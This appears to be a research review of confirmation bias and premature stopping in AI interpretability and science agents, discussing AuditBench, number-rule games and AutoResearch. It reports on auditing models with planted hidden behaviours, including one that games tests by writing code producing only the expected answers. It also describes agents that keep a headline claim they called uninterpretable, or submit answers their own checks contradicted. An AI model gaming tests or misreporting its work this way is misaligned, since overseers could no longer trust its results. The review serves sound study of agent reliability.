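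The agents succeeded 13% of the time, but fixation may not have caused all the failures. Anthropic also reports that its agents had trouble keeping track of a long investigation. An agent that forgets why it rejected an idea may return to it, which could look much like fixation in a trace. The success rate may also be inflated, because Anthropic used the same puzzle to develop and test the agent.

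In one published trace, an agent did change its mind. According to Anthropic's summary of the run, by turn 30 the agent had attributed the target's odd habits to a commercial bias in the model that scored the target's answers during training. It spent much of the first 100 turns talking with the target to catalogue more habits. At turn 126, it searched the training data, found more than 175 passages that matched the habits, and traced them to a fictional research study. Six turns later, it dropped its earlier hypothesis and proposed that the target had learned the habits from invented research papers.

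Cataloguing odd habits was unlikely to correct the first idea, because another odd habit, especially one like recommending bottled water, would fit a commercial bias about as well as it fits training on invented papers. Searching the training data was a better test because the two hypotheses predicted different results.

The agent then continued for almost 650 more turns. It found the same habits in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, and reasoned that studies of AI training would never cover such subjects. By the end it had widened its explanation to coordinated fabrication across virtually all areas of knowledge, with a stated confidence of 95%. The habits in these conversations also fit a simpler explanation, that a habit learned in one subject carries over to others. An agent can evidently drop a wrong first idea after 100 turns and still become very confident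 in a later one while another explanation still fits.

### Borrowed hypotheses

An agent can also fixate on ideas that come from a tool. In February 2026, *AuditBench* tested an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 against language models with planted behaviours, with 16 runs for each combination of target and tool set. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours.

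In one condition, the agent could also read summaries of conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, had already held with the target. Petri's default scripts mostly offer the target chances to commit sabotage. Overall success fell slightly, to 30.9%, but the results for individual behaviours changed much more:

| Planted behaviour | Ordinary conversation only | With Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
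| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Agents that read the summaries questioned the target themselves about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as that the target wanted to preserve itself. Agents without the summaries almost never raised these ideas. The developers' limit on how much text an agent could write did not include tool output, so the summaries did not directly use up the space for questions. The agents seem to have relied on the summaries in place of a search that would have worked better for some targets.

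A tool that produced false evidence did more damage. The developers altered some targets' internal activity to try to make their answers more honest, but the altered targets often confessed to faults they did not have. The agents mistakenly trusted these confessions as evidence and spent their effort investigating them. Success fell to 22.3%.

*AuditBench* cannot show premature stopping, because the software kept prompting the agent to continue until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent could also fixate on a wrong idea throughout a run and still succeed, because it could give up to ten guesses at the end and needed only one to be right.

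### Evidence left unused or misread

The Haiku 4.5 agents could not choose when to end a run, but they gave up early on particular tools. According to a post that accompanied *AuditBench* in March 2026, agents often called a useful tool only 5 to 10 times before returning to ordinary conversation. One tool let the agent give the target raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. In two-thirds of the runs that offered this tool, the agent never used it.

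Overall success rose to 58.0% when a second language model wrote a varied set of texts for the tool and returned all the results. In targets that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, this approach almost always revealed some behaviours that agents operating the tool themselves found in only about 15% of runs.

Agents also chose weak tests with the tools they did use. Another tool let them write the opening words of the target's reply, which can push a model into an answer it would normally avoid, but they often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway. Such a test has almost no expected information gain, because the target will respond much as it would have without the tool.

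In other runs, the agent saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents read it as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user) and missed the planted behaviour. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool pointed to features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating.

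Some of this behaviour may have a cause other than confirmation bias. *AuditBench* suggests that generating the right hypothesis from many possibilities is harder than checking it. In one result that supports this, the agent could test an idea properly once a tool had suggested it. A set of targets expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one such target, the agent detected this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that listed active features, some of them related to AI governance.

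Two GPT-4 runs that Schwettmann and colleagues printed in full show errors that neither bias nor a lack of ideas explains well. In one, the planted function was a smooth step that falls from 9.7 to 0.7 as its input rises from about 3 to 9. GPT-4 searched sensibly, trying the ends of the range, then a few points between them, then every whole number from −50 to 50. It then reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0, although its own data included values of 9.7 at 0 and 8.05 at 5, where the value would be 0.7 if its description were right. GPT-4 misread the numbers rather than defending an earlier hypothesis, since it had none about where the drop was.

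In the other run, the planted concept was road transport. GPT-4 tried a mixture of words and found high scores for "car" (0.98) and "bus" (0.98) but only 0.13 for "train". It guessed ground transportation, then tested two words that should score high, "motorcycle" and "scooter", and three that should not, "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship". The five scores fit the guess well enough, and GPT-4 stopped testing.

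This agent ran more negative tests than positive ones after forming its guess, so a count of test types would make it look careful. Its answer was still slightly too broad, an error that negative tests cannot expose. To catch it, the agent needed to run a positive test such as "tram" or "subway", or reconsider the low score it already had for "train". The agent in Gordon's example made the opposite mistake, giving an answer that was too narrow because it left out trains.

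### What further experiments add

An agent that chooses informative experiments and learns from them should usually do better than a model that reads a fixed set of results once. Haklay and colleagues compared the two in March 2026, using Claude Opus 4.1 for both. Their agent studied components of six circuits that earlier researchers had explained. It began with results from 10 texts and then designed its own tests, making 6,382 tool calls across all the runs. The single-pass system received results from a fixed set of experiments and immediately wrote its explanation.

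GPT-5 judged the explanations by matching each one to a role in the published account. The two systems were similarly accurate, and the agent had no consistent advantage.

In a second comparison, Haklay and colleagues tested each system's groups of components without using the published answers. They swapped the internal weights of components in the same group, which should barely change the network's output if the components do the same job. Across five circuits, the agent's groups scored higher on average in two and lower in three, and most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

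The agent's experiments were not necessarily poor. While studying a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the agent asked whether a component was specific to giving. It ran a negative test of this hypothesis by trying "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also tried companies in place of people, and sentences in which both people act.

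Haklay and colleagues point out that scoring the final answer hides this process. Their evaluation gave the agent no credit for reaching a conclusion by a better route. The scoring was also coarse, because the published accounts divide each circuit into only two to seven roles, and a rough explanation could easily match the same role as a refined one. An agent that ruled out three rival explanations would then receive the same mark as a model that made a lucky guess.

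The researchers also tested how much Claude Opus 4.1 relied on experimental results. They used the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, because the model could recite the published account of it from memory. They scrambled each result at random, for example by reassigning a list of probabilities to different words, and mixed the scrambled version with the original:

Result shown = (1 − α) × original + α × scrambled

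At α = 0 the model received the real results, and at α = 1 it received only scrambled ones. For both the agent and the single-pass system, accuracy changed little up to about α = 0.7 and then fell substantially. The model therefore used the results at least to some extent, because accuracy should have stayed level up to α = 1 if it had been answering from memory alone.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because the model may have either fallen back on memory when the results became confusing or recovered the real pattern from the noise. Suppose a component gives one word 0.9 of its attention and nine others share 0.1. At α = 0.7, the results show the right word with about 0.28 of the attention and a randomly chosen word with about 0.63. Any single result is misleading, but if the random word differs from text to text, the right one will stand out across ten texts.

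The scrambling test also does not detect confirmation bias, because an agent can depend heavily on its results and still choose only experiments that are likely to favour its guess.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) describes an agent that keeps several competing hypotheses about a feature. It tests each one with 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. The agent stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the leading hypothesis is stable and no new counterexamples appear.

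For one feature, the first label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that the main cause of the activation was informal French. For another feature, quite different explanations remained competitive, including code and equations, and medical research. The agent reported that the feature might have more than one meaning instead of choosing one explanation.

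Marin-Llobet and Ferrando then ranked the original label against the refined ones on seven measures. A refined label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the Claude figure rests on only 60 features. These percentages alone do not establish that refinement helped, because one original label competed against up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good and their ranks were independent, a refined label would come first 80% of the time. Refined labels for the same feature tend to resemble each other, which would lower the chance level.

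### The missing rate

None of these studies, all from 2026 or earlier, reports how often agents show confirmation bias on targets with planted answers. *AuditBench* and the study by Schwettmann and colleagues used planted answers, but scored the agents' conclusions and not how the agents reached them. Anthropic also used a planted answer and named fixation as a weakness, but did not count the runs in which it occurred. Haklay and colleagues recorded the agents' process in detail, but the components they studied had no planted answers.

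To measure how often agents stop too early, someone would have to read the traces of many runs on planted targets and record which rival hypotheses still fit the results when the agent answered in each run. Success rates can't replace this measurement. GPT-4's 48% failure rate in 2023 combines failures from early stopping, narrow search and misread numbers, and some of its successes probably came from runs that stopped too soon on a guess that happened to be right.

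In *AuditBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 used its questions to pursue Petri's ideas in half of the runs where it read Petri's summaries. This is the closest available figure to a measure of how often agents protect their own hypotheses against contrary results, but it measures how often they followed another system's suggestions.

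## How strongly do language models favour tests that fit their guess?

Researchers have counted how often language models choose tests that agree with their hypothesis in a guessing game with numbers, a simpler setting than interpretability. Klayman and Ha analysed the same game. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, used it to find out whether intelligent adults try to refute their own ideas.

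### The 2-4-6 game

Wason showed 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them these fit a simple rule. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, writing down a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt "highly confident". If they were wrong, they could continue until they found the rule, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

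The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". The starting triple suggests a narrower rule, such as "even numbers increasing by two". Every triple that fits this guess also fits the real rule, so positive tests always get a "yes". A negative test such as 1, 17, 23 also gets a "yes", which refutes the guess.

Six students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. Eventually, 21 of the 29 found the correct rule. The six who were right at first had a mean I:C ratio (negative tests divided by positive tests) of 1.79 and tried 8.0 triples on average before announcing, compared with 0.24 and 3.7 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of those 22 never tried a triple that conflicted with any reason they had given, and 18 announced a rule that included their reason for the first triple. One-sided testing, early fixation and premature stopping occurred together,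 so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the wrong announcements.

Unlike later researchers, Wason compared each reason with every later triple as well as the one it came with, so a student's ratio rose whenever she moved on to a new idea. One successful student tried nine triples, each of which fit the reason she gave for it. Checking each triple only against its own reason would give her a ratio of 0, but Wason's method gives between 2.2 and 2.5, depending on how one reads her first reason. His figure of 1.79 is therefore a poor baseline for the language models below.

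### The same game with language models

In April 2026, Jhaveri and colleagues reported results for eight models, all from 2024 or 2025. They ran three of them both with and without reasoning (text that the model writes for itself before it replies), giving eleven sets of results.

The test set has 16 hidden rules in four groups of four. Each group comes with five starting triples that fit all four of its rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". Each triple starts four episodes, one for each rule in its group, for a total of 80. A model that guesses from the triple alone can expect to be right at most a quarter of the time, so it has to run tests to do better.

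Each episode has 45 tests. The model states a guess, proposes a triple, learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule and then states its next guess. A second language model classifies each test by translating the latest guess into a short program that checks whether the triple fits the guess. One of the researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197. The ratio pools all episodes, counting tests up to the first correct guess, or all 45 if the model never finds the rule.

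In a sample episode, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is "all numbers are even". The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, and repeats its guess after getting a "yes" each time. Both tests were positive, so its ratio so far is 0. The guess would have been refuted by a "yes" to the negative test 2, 4, 6 or a "no" to the positive test 3, 5, 5. The model made the mistakes of testing only even numbers and always keeping the last two equal, but the ratio measures only the second mistake.

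These are the results with the ordinary instructions:

| Model | Reasoning | Right before any test | Solved | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 1% | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 18% | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 23% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 5% | 21% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | No | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 9% | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 13% | 34% | 0.19 |
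| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 15% | 41% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | 8% | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 11% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 9% | 73% | 0.66 |

All eleven models ran more positive tests, which fit their guess, than negative ones, which didn't. Qwen3-32B with reasoning ran about seven positive tests for each negative one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran about three for every two. GPT-4o gained nothing from testing, since every rule it found was its first guess.

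An even split is not a neutral standard, though. Only one triple in eight is all odd, so a player who guessed "all odd" and tested triples at random would have a ratio of about 7. The models clearly do pick triples that fit their guesses. But no particular ratio shows that a player is testing well. Random testing would be a bad strategy for a rule like "all prime", for example, because only about one triple in 500 satisfies it and almost every answer would be "no".

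### Does a higher ratio bring more success?

Jhaveri and colleagues found that models with higher ratios solved more episodes, both among models with reasoning and among those without. Their calculation includes results from the same models under two other sets of instructions, written to reduce the bias. With the ordinary instructions alone, the rank correlation is 0.66 for the six models with reasoning and 0.80 for the five without, but with so few models, correlations this large could arise by chance. For all eleven together, the correlation is only 0.11.

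It falls so low because turning reasoning on raised the success rate but cut the ratio by more than half in all three Qwen3 models. These models must have improved in some other way, perhaps by drawing better guesses from the same answers. Some of the negative tests run without reasoning may also have been accidental. If a model guesses "all prime" and then proposes a triple containing 91, which is 7 × 13, the program records a negative test whether or not the model meant to run one.

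How often a model solves episodes can also affect its ratio. An unsolved episode contributes 45 tests and a solved one usually far fewer, so roughly 85% of the counted tests for Qwen3-32B with reasoning come from episodes it failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.85 in the episodes it solved and 0.56 in the others. A model like this would raise its overall ratio by solving more episodes, even if it never changed how it tested. Qwen3-8B with reasoning showed the opposite pattern, with a slightly higher ratio in failed episodes (0.15 against 0.10).

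A set of mostly narrow hidden rules might also weaken or reverse the link between the ratio and success. Three of the 16 rules used are very narrow: "all prime", "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". Each of the other 13 covers at least 12% of all possible triples, and "at least one odd" covers 88%. When a rule is broad, a guess is likely to be too narrow, and Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests fail in that case. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 92% of the rules about number properties, a category that includes the three narrow ones, but only 40% of the rules about signs, such as "mixed signs".

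A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that the models' bias came more from failing to generate rival rules than from a fixed preference for tests that fit their guess. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, a list of candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests per episode. The models' ratios were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 in the main experiment, and they solved 69% to 79% of the episodes. Part of the higher success rate reflects the fact that choosing from a list is easier. The higher ratios are harder to explain that way, because a model with a fixed preference could still have chosen tests that fit its guess.

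In this experiment, the ratio still correlated with success across combinations of model, instructions and starting triple, but weakly (0.34). Instructions to test opposites doubled the ratios of the two larger models, to about 1.9 and 2.0, but raised their success rates by at most two percentage points. In the main experiment, the same instructions raised both the ratio and the success rate in models with reasoning. This result is better evidence of a causal link than a comparison between models, although the instructions could also help by prompting new ideas.

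### Who decides when to stop?

Wason's students chose when to announce a rule, but the language models had to complete all 45 tests. The models never learned whether a guess was right, and they received credit if any guess matched the rule, even if they dropped it on the next turn. The experiment therefore measures one-sided testing but provides no evidence on premature stopping. It may also overstate the performance of models that would have stopped early. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 11 tests on average in the episodes it solved, about three times as many as Wason's unsuccessful students ran before their first announcement.

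The player does decide when to commit in a benchmark by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, based on the card game Eleusis. A secret rule determines which cards the game accepts. The player has up to 30 turns to play cards and may guess the rule on any of them. Waiting one more turn costs a point and a wrong guess costs two, so a player with probability p of being right should guess when

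p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2, which means p > 2/3.

The benchmark covered 15 model configurations, all using models released in 2025, and asked for a confidence level on every turn. When models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Most made more than one wrong guess for every two rounds, roughly the rate that would have balanced the penalties for guessing wrong and for waiting. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 were among the hastiest. GPT 5.2 Pro was too cautious, making only 0.13 wrong guesses per round but waiting an average of 4.6 turns after it had the right rule. Hugging Face did not analyse whether the cards were positive or negative tests of the current guess, so these results cannot show whether hasty models also favour tests that fit their guess.

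### Newer models

The closest replication, *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026), used words instead of numbers. It gave each player three items from a hidden category and up to 20 turns. On each turn the player could test three more items or guess the category, and a wrong guess only used up that turn. The starting items always came from a smaller category inside the hidden one. For example, a player might see a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid, all electrical devices, when the answer was "artifact". First guesses were therefore usually too narrow, and only negative tests could correct them. This design makes a high share of positive tests easier to interpret as a fault than in the number game, but it leaves out the cases in which positive tests work well.

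GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its 100 games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. It ran about 2.7 negative tests for every positive one, so it did not favour tests that fit its guess. The models without reasoning won between 33% and 41% of their games, and 66% to 82% of their tests were positive. However, GPT-5-Nano, which does reason, won only 12%. These counts are not strictly comparable with the I:C ratio, because Bertolazzi and colleagues classified a test by what the player seemed to intend, and called it negative if the player expected at least one of the three items to fail. Each model also classified its own tests, in separate calls.

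Models that ran more positive tests won fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models). The pattern also appeared within models, so differences in overall ability between models cannot fully explain it. GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were 20% positive in games it won and 50% positive in games it lost. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between language models, a player whose tests are 25% positive has about a 71% chance of winning, and one whose tests are 75% positive has about a 24% chance. However, the statistical model does not adjust for category, and "artifact" was both the hardest category and the one with the most positive tests. A hard category might therefore cause both the losses and the positive tests.

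One game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost shows how little negative tests can achieve without good hypotheses. Starting from the relay, coil and solenoid, the model learned that gears, springs and pulleys fit the hidden category and that a rock, a tree and a river did not. It guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which was wrong but close. Three turns later it found that a desk, a sofa and a lamp also fit. "Man-made objects" now agreed with every result, but the model never proposed it. It tried "non-living things" and syllable counts before running out of turns. It had run nine negative tests and five positive ones, a ratio of 1.8.

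Evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from a different task. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), published in November, measured a confirmation effect in agents that search for information, alongside two comparison conditions:

| Model | Confirmation effect (percentage points) | Comparison conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.2 | 0.0 and +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 and −1.5 |
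| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 and −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +42.0 | +41.0 and +42.5 |
| GLM-5 | +21.2 | 0.0 and +1.5 |

The effects for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a large effect, but the effect was almost the same in the comparison conditions, so it is weak evidence of confirmation bias in particular. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 show the pattern expected from a real bias. Because the effect varies so much between models, a ratio measured in GPT-4o or Qwen3 is a poor guide to how an interpretability agent built on a newer model will behave. Searching for information is also a different task from designing experiments.

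### From number triples to neurons

An interpretability agent that tests its guess "trains" only on pictures of trains makes the same mistake. The number game is good evidence that language models can behave this way even when tests carry no penalty and every answer is correct. The size of the effect is probably different for interpretability agents, since it changed even between two games in Jhaveri and colleagues' study. In the second game, the player puts objects on a machine to find out which of them switch it on. The ratio for Qwen3-32B with reasoning rose from 0.14 with number triples to 0.54 with the machine, and the ratio for QwQ-32B rose from 0.36 to 0.89.

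A neuron also returns a graded activation, while the number game returns only "yes" or "no", and this can make positive tests more useful. Suppose an agent thinks that the imagined stripe neuron responds to zebras. A distant zebra might produce an activation of 4 and a close-up of a zebra's flank 9.6. Both pictures are positive tests, but the difference suggests that the neuron responds to stripes. With yes-or-no answers, both would count as "yes" and the agent would miss this clue. On the other hand, an agent that gets an unwelcome result from a neuron can blame the picture, which it can't do in the number game.

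The resources each test requires also matter. The models in the number game had 45 free tests, while Haklay and colleagues' agent made about 14 tool calls per component. With so few calls, one or two negative tests change an agent's ratio considerably.

The ratio is harder to compute for hypotheses about neurons than for number rules. A program can check whether 2, 4, 4 fits "the last two numbers are equal", but someone has to judge whether a zebra-print handbag fits "zebras". When an agent keeps several hypotheses at once, a test can also be positive for one and negative for another.

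Measuring what a test achieves avoids some of these problems. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) tracks how quickly people and models narrow down 32 possible explanations of how a machine works. No such list exists for a neuron, because its concept could be almost anything. Bertolazzi and colleagues instead measured the share of tests that refuted the player's current guess, which was 49.5% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. Researchers could compute the same share for an agent that studies synthetic neurons if the agent writes down its hypothesis before each experiment.

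## Do agents change their minds when results go against them?

An agent that tests the hypothesis "zebras" only on pictures of zebras never gets a contrary result to disregard. If it also tries a striped shirt, it gets one and has to decide how to respond. Counting negative tests measures only how agents choose experiments. To measure how they treat the results, researchers have to find the runs in which a result contradicted the hypothesis, then count how often the agent kept the hypothesis without a good reason.

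Nobody has published a count of how often interpretability agents give up a hypothesis when results go against it. Haklay and colleagues scrambled the results shown to their circuit agent, but they were testing whether it used its results at all, not whether it gave up a hypothesis. The evidence in this section comes from agents that did general science, such as identifying chemicals and analysing gene data, and not from agents that studied the inside of a neural network.

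### Contradictions left standing

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had to work out the structure of a molecule from its spectra. The agent proposed a molecule with an isopropyl group and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, arguing that simulations can have errors. A simulator can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but that does not explain the mismatch, because the number six comes from the proposed structure.

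This run was one of more than 25,000 in the study, which appeared in April 2026 and covered eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as molecular simulation, mainly required the agent to follow a known procedure. Others required it to form and test hypotheses about, for example, which metal ions a solution contained or how a hidden network of resistors was wired. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

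To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 626 traces. It marked each hypothesis, test, result and interpretation, then linked them with labels such as "contradicts" or "updates to". A program searched the resulting diagrams for predefined patterns. For example, it counted a contradiction as unaddressed when a hypothesis had a "contradicts" link but no later revision or alternative.

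| Pattern found in the trace | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A result went unused | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| The agent never revised a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Refuting evidence led to a revision | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |
| A contradiction was left standing | not reported | 23% | 24% | 8% |

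A trace counts in the first row if the agent left even one result unused, and the labelling treated every tool response as evidence, even a list of files. The figures do not mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence or refused to revise 71% of the time. If an agent had only a 5% chance of overlooking each result, a run with 20 results would still have a 64% chance of being counted. This may be why the rate was highest in tasks that followed a known procedure (82%) and lower in those that required hypotheses (60%).

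The 71% also includes agents whose first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which no result contradicted the agent's hypothesis.

The last row is the closest measure of how often agents disregard contrary results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left a contradiction unresolved in 23% of traces but revised a hypothesis after refuting evidence in 41%, so it seems to have revised more often than not. GPT-4o did the two about equally often. These comparisons are rough because one trace can contain both patterns. GPT-OSS-120B's low figure of 8% is not necessarily a good sign, since 72% of its traces contained a hypothesis it never tested, and an untested hypothesis is less likely to be contradicted.

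### How far can the labels be trusted?

The labelling model had instructions to omit any link it was unsure about. Several failures are defined by a missing link, so each omission could make an agent look worse. For example, a result with no link to a later step counts as unused, and a revision without its link is not counted.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces, and pairs of them agreed 92.6% of the time. But they approved nearly every label, and two people who each approved 96% of labels at random would agree about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.067, where 1 is perfect agreement. When one expert found an error, the others usually did not see it. The experts also seem to have judged only the labels the model produced, so their review would not reveal links the model had left out.

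Ríos-García and colleagues give conflicting figures for how often agents changed their minds after refuting evidence. The appendix text gives 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but a table in the appendix gives 41% and 21%. The table is consistent with the 26% in the main results. The labelling model was also one of the three models under study.

In one experiment that does not depend on the labels, the researchers started agents partway through an earlier run, with its reasoning and results already in the conversation. Agents that took over near the end of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time in the two hypothesis-driven chemistry tasks, but at least 40% of the time in a machine-learning task that followed a known procedure. The chemistry agents apparently found it hard to discard wrong reasoning that was already in the conversation. However, some may have been unable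 to recover because one of the tasks supplied a limited amount of the sample and the earlier run had already used part of it.

### Evidence that points the other way

A more direct test is to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), using 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. They prepared one version of each dataset without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence supported a different option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had worked.

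One question was which of four genes marks the cells that line blood vessels in a human tendon. The answer is PECAM1. In the reversed version, the researchers swapped the values for PECAM1 and PAX7, so that the data supported PAX7. The answer was still PECAM1 in 11 of 16 runs by six agents.

Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The two GPT models behaved similarly:

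| Model | Score with original data | Score with no data | Followed reversed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% |

With so few questions, the differences between models are uncertain. The 95% interval for how often a model follows reversed evidence is 30% to 74% for Sonnet 5 and 52% to 91% for Haiku 4.5.

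The second column suggests that many answers did not change because the models already knew most of them. Zhang and Li tested this explanation on ten questions by replacing gene names with meaningless codes. The Claude models' score without data fell from 87% to 27%, roughly chance, while their score with the original data barely changed. With the codes, the models followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So the agents could read the data well enough, but prior knowledge probably kept them from acting on it.

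When the evidence was removed, the Claude models said in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When PECAM1 was missing from the tendon data, Opus 5.5 noted its absence and then chose it as "the only option left".

The question format explains part of this. The agents had to pick one of four options, and ruling out the other three is a sensible way to do so. When the researchers added an "insufficient data" option, the Claude models chose it in 57% of runs with missing evidence and never with intact data. The new option helped less with reversed evidence, where the score for the original answer fell only from 30% to 21%.

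Each run in the study started afresh with one version of the data, so "keeping" an answer means giving the same answer as in a separate run. The study therefore does not show agents abandoning or defending their own hypotheses. An agent explaining a well-known circuit is in a similar position to the agents that could see gene names, because it may remember the published account. If the agent is explaining an unfamiliar neuron, it has no such account to remember, but it does have its own earlier guesses, whose influence this experiment did not test.

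### Objections that change nothing

Sometimes an agent raises an objection to its own conclusion and then dismisses it. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* suspected that its artificial data were too hard, then gave three reasons to reject the idea, none of which addresses the difficulty of the data. One relied on a pattern that the agent had built into the data, another cited a comparison condition in which models scored 100%, and the third compared two different kinds of model.

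In the agent's first version of the data, the signals had amplitudes between 0.4 and 1.2, and accuracy reached 100%. In the final version, the amplitudes were only about 0.15, with a good deal of noise, and accuracy was lower. The agent could have reported the two versions side by side, which would have shown that the lower accuracy depended on a setting it had chosen. Instead, it protected the conclusion that its hypothesis had failed, so an agent can be biased towards "refuted" as well as towards "confirmed".

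In another run, an agent reported that a simple model forecast energy use 22.4% better than a neural network. In its own review, the agent wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It did not retrain the network, and it left the claim in the opening of its abstract.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers 800 runs by eight combinations of model and software, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a severe flaw but did not fix it. In 60.8%, it acknowledged contrary evidence but ignored it in its conclusions.

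An AI judge made these classifications. It agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75), but the researchers do not report agreement for each type of failure, and they have less confidence in the category that includes unfixed flaws. The agents' reports also had a field for the weakest point of the work, so the judge would have found some self-criticism in most runs, but agents did not have to act on it. Some newer systems, including *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) and *EvoSCM* (2026), make agents record how each result changes their beliefs.

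Agents may reject a false claim more easily when it comes from someone else. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by when their light reached a simulated detector. In five of the runs, the instructions wrongly stated that electrons produce a larger share of early light. All five agents measured the share, found that it was about twice as large for muons, and rejected the claim.

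One of the five then chose a different measure and justified it by attributing a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds to the muons' path, although its own data showed a total spread of only 6.73 nanoseconds at the shortest distance. Five runs of one simulation are weak evidence, and the instructions had told the agents to calculate the quantity that exposed the false claim. Still, this run shows that an agent can miss its own error even after correcting someone else's.

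### When one contrary result is not enough

Keeping a hypothesis after a contrary result can be reasonable, because experiments are noisy and tools fail. Suppose an agent gives "zebras" a probability P, and the only serious rival is "stripes". It requests a striped shirt and gets a high activation, which "stripes" predicts and "zebras" does not. If the test gives the wrong result with probability e, the probability of "zebras" becomes

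P(after) = P × e / [P × e + (1 − P) × (1 − e)]

This is below one half whenever P is less than 1 − e. One contrary result should therefore overturn the hypothesis if the agent was less sure of it than the test is reliable. With an error rate of 10%, the dividing line is a probability of 0.90:

| Probability of "zebras" before | After one contrary result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
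| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.05 | Less than 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The later columns assume that the errors are independent. An agent that starts with 0.95 confidence in "zebras" can reasonably keep that hypothesis after one contrary result from a striped shirt, but it should be less confident and run the test again. The isopropyl agent had no good reason to keep its hypothesis, because counting the hydrogen atoms in a known structure almost never goes wrong.

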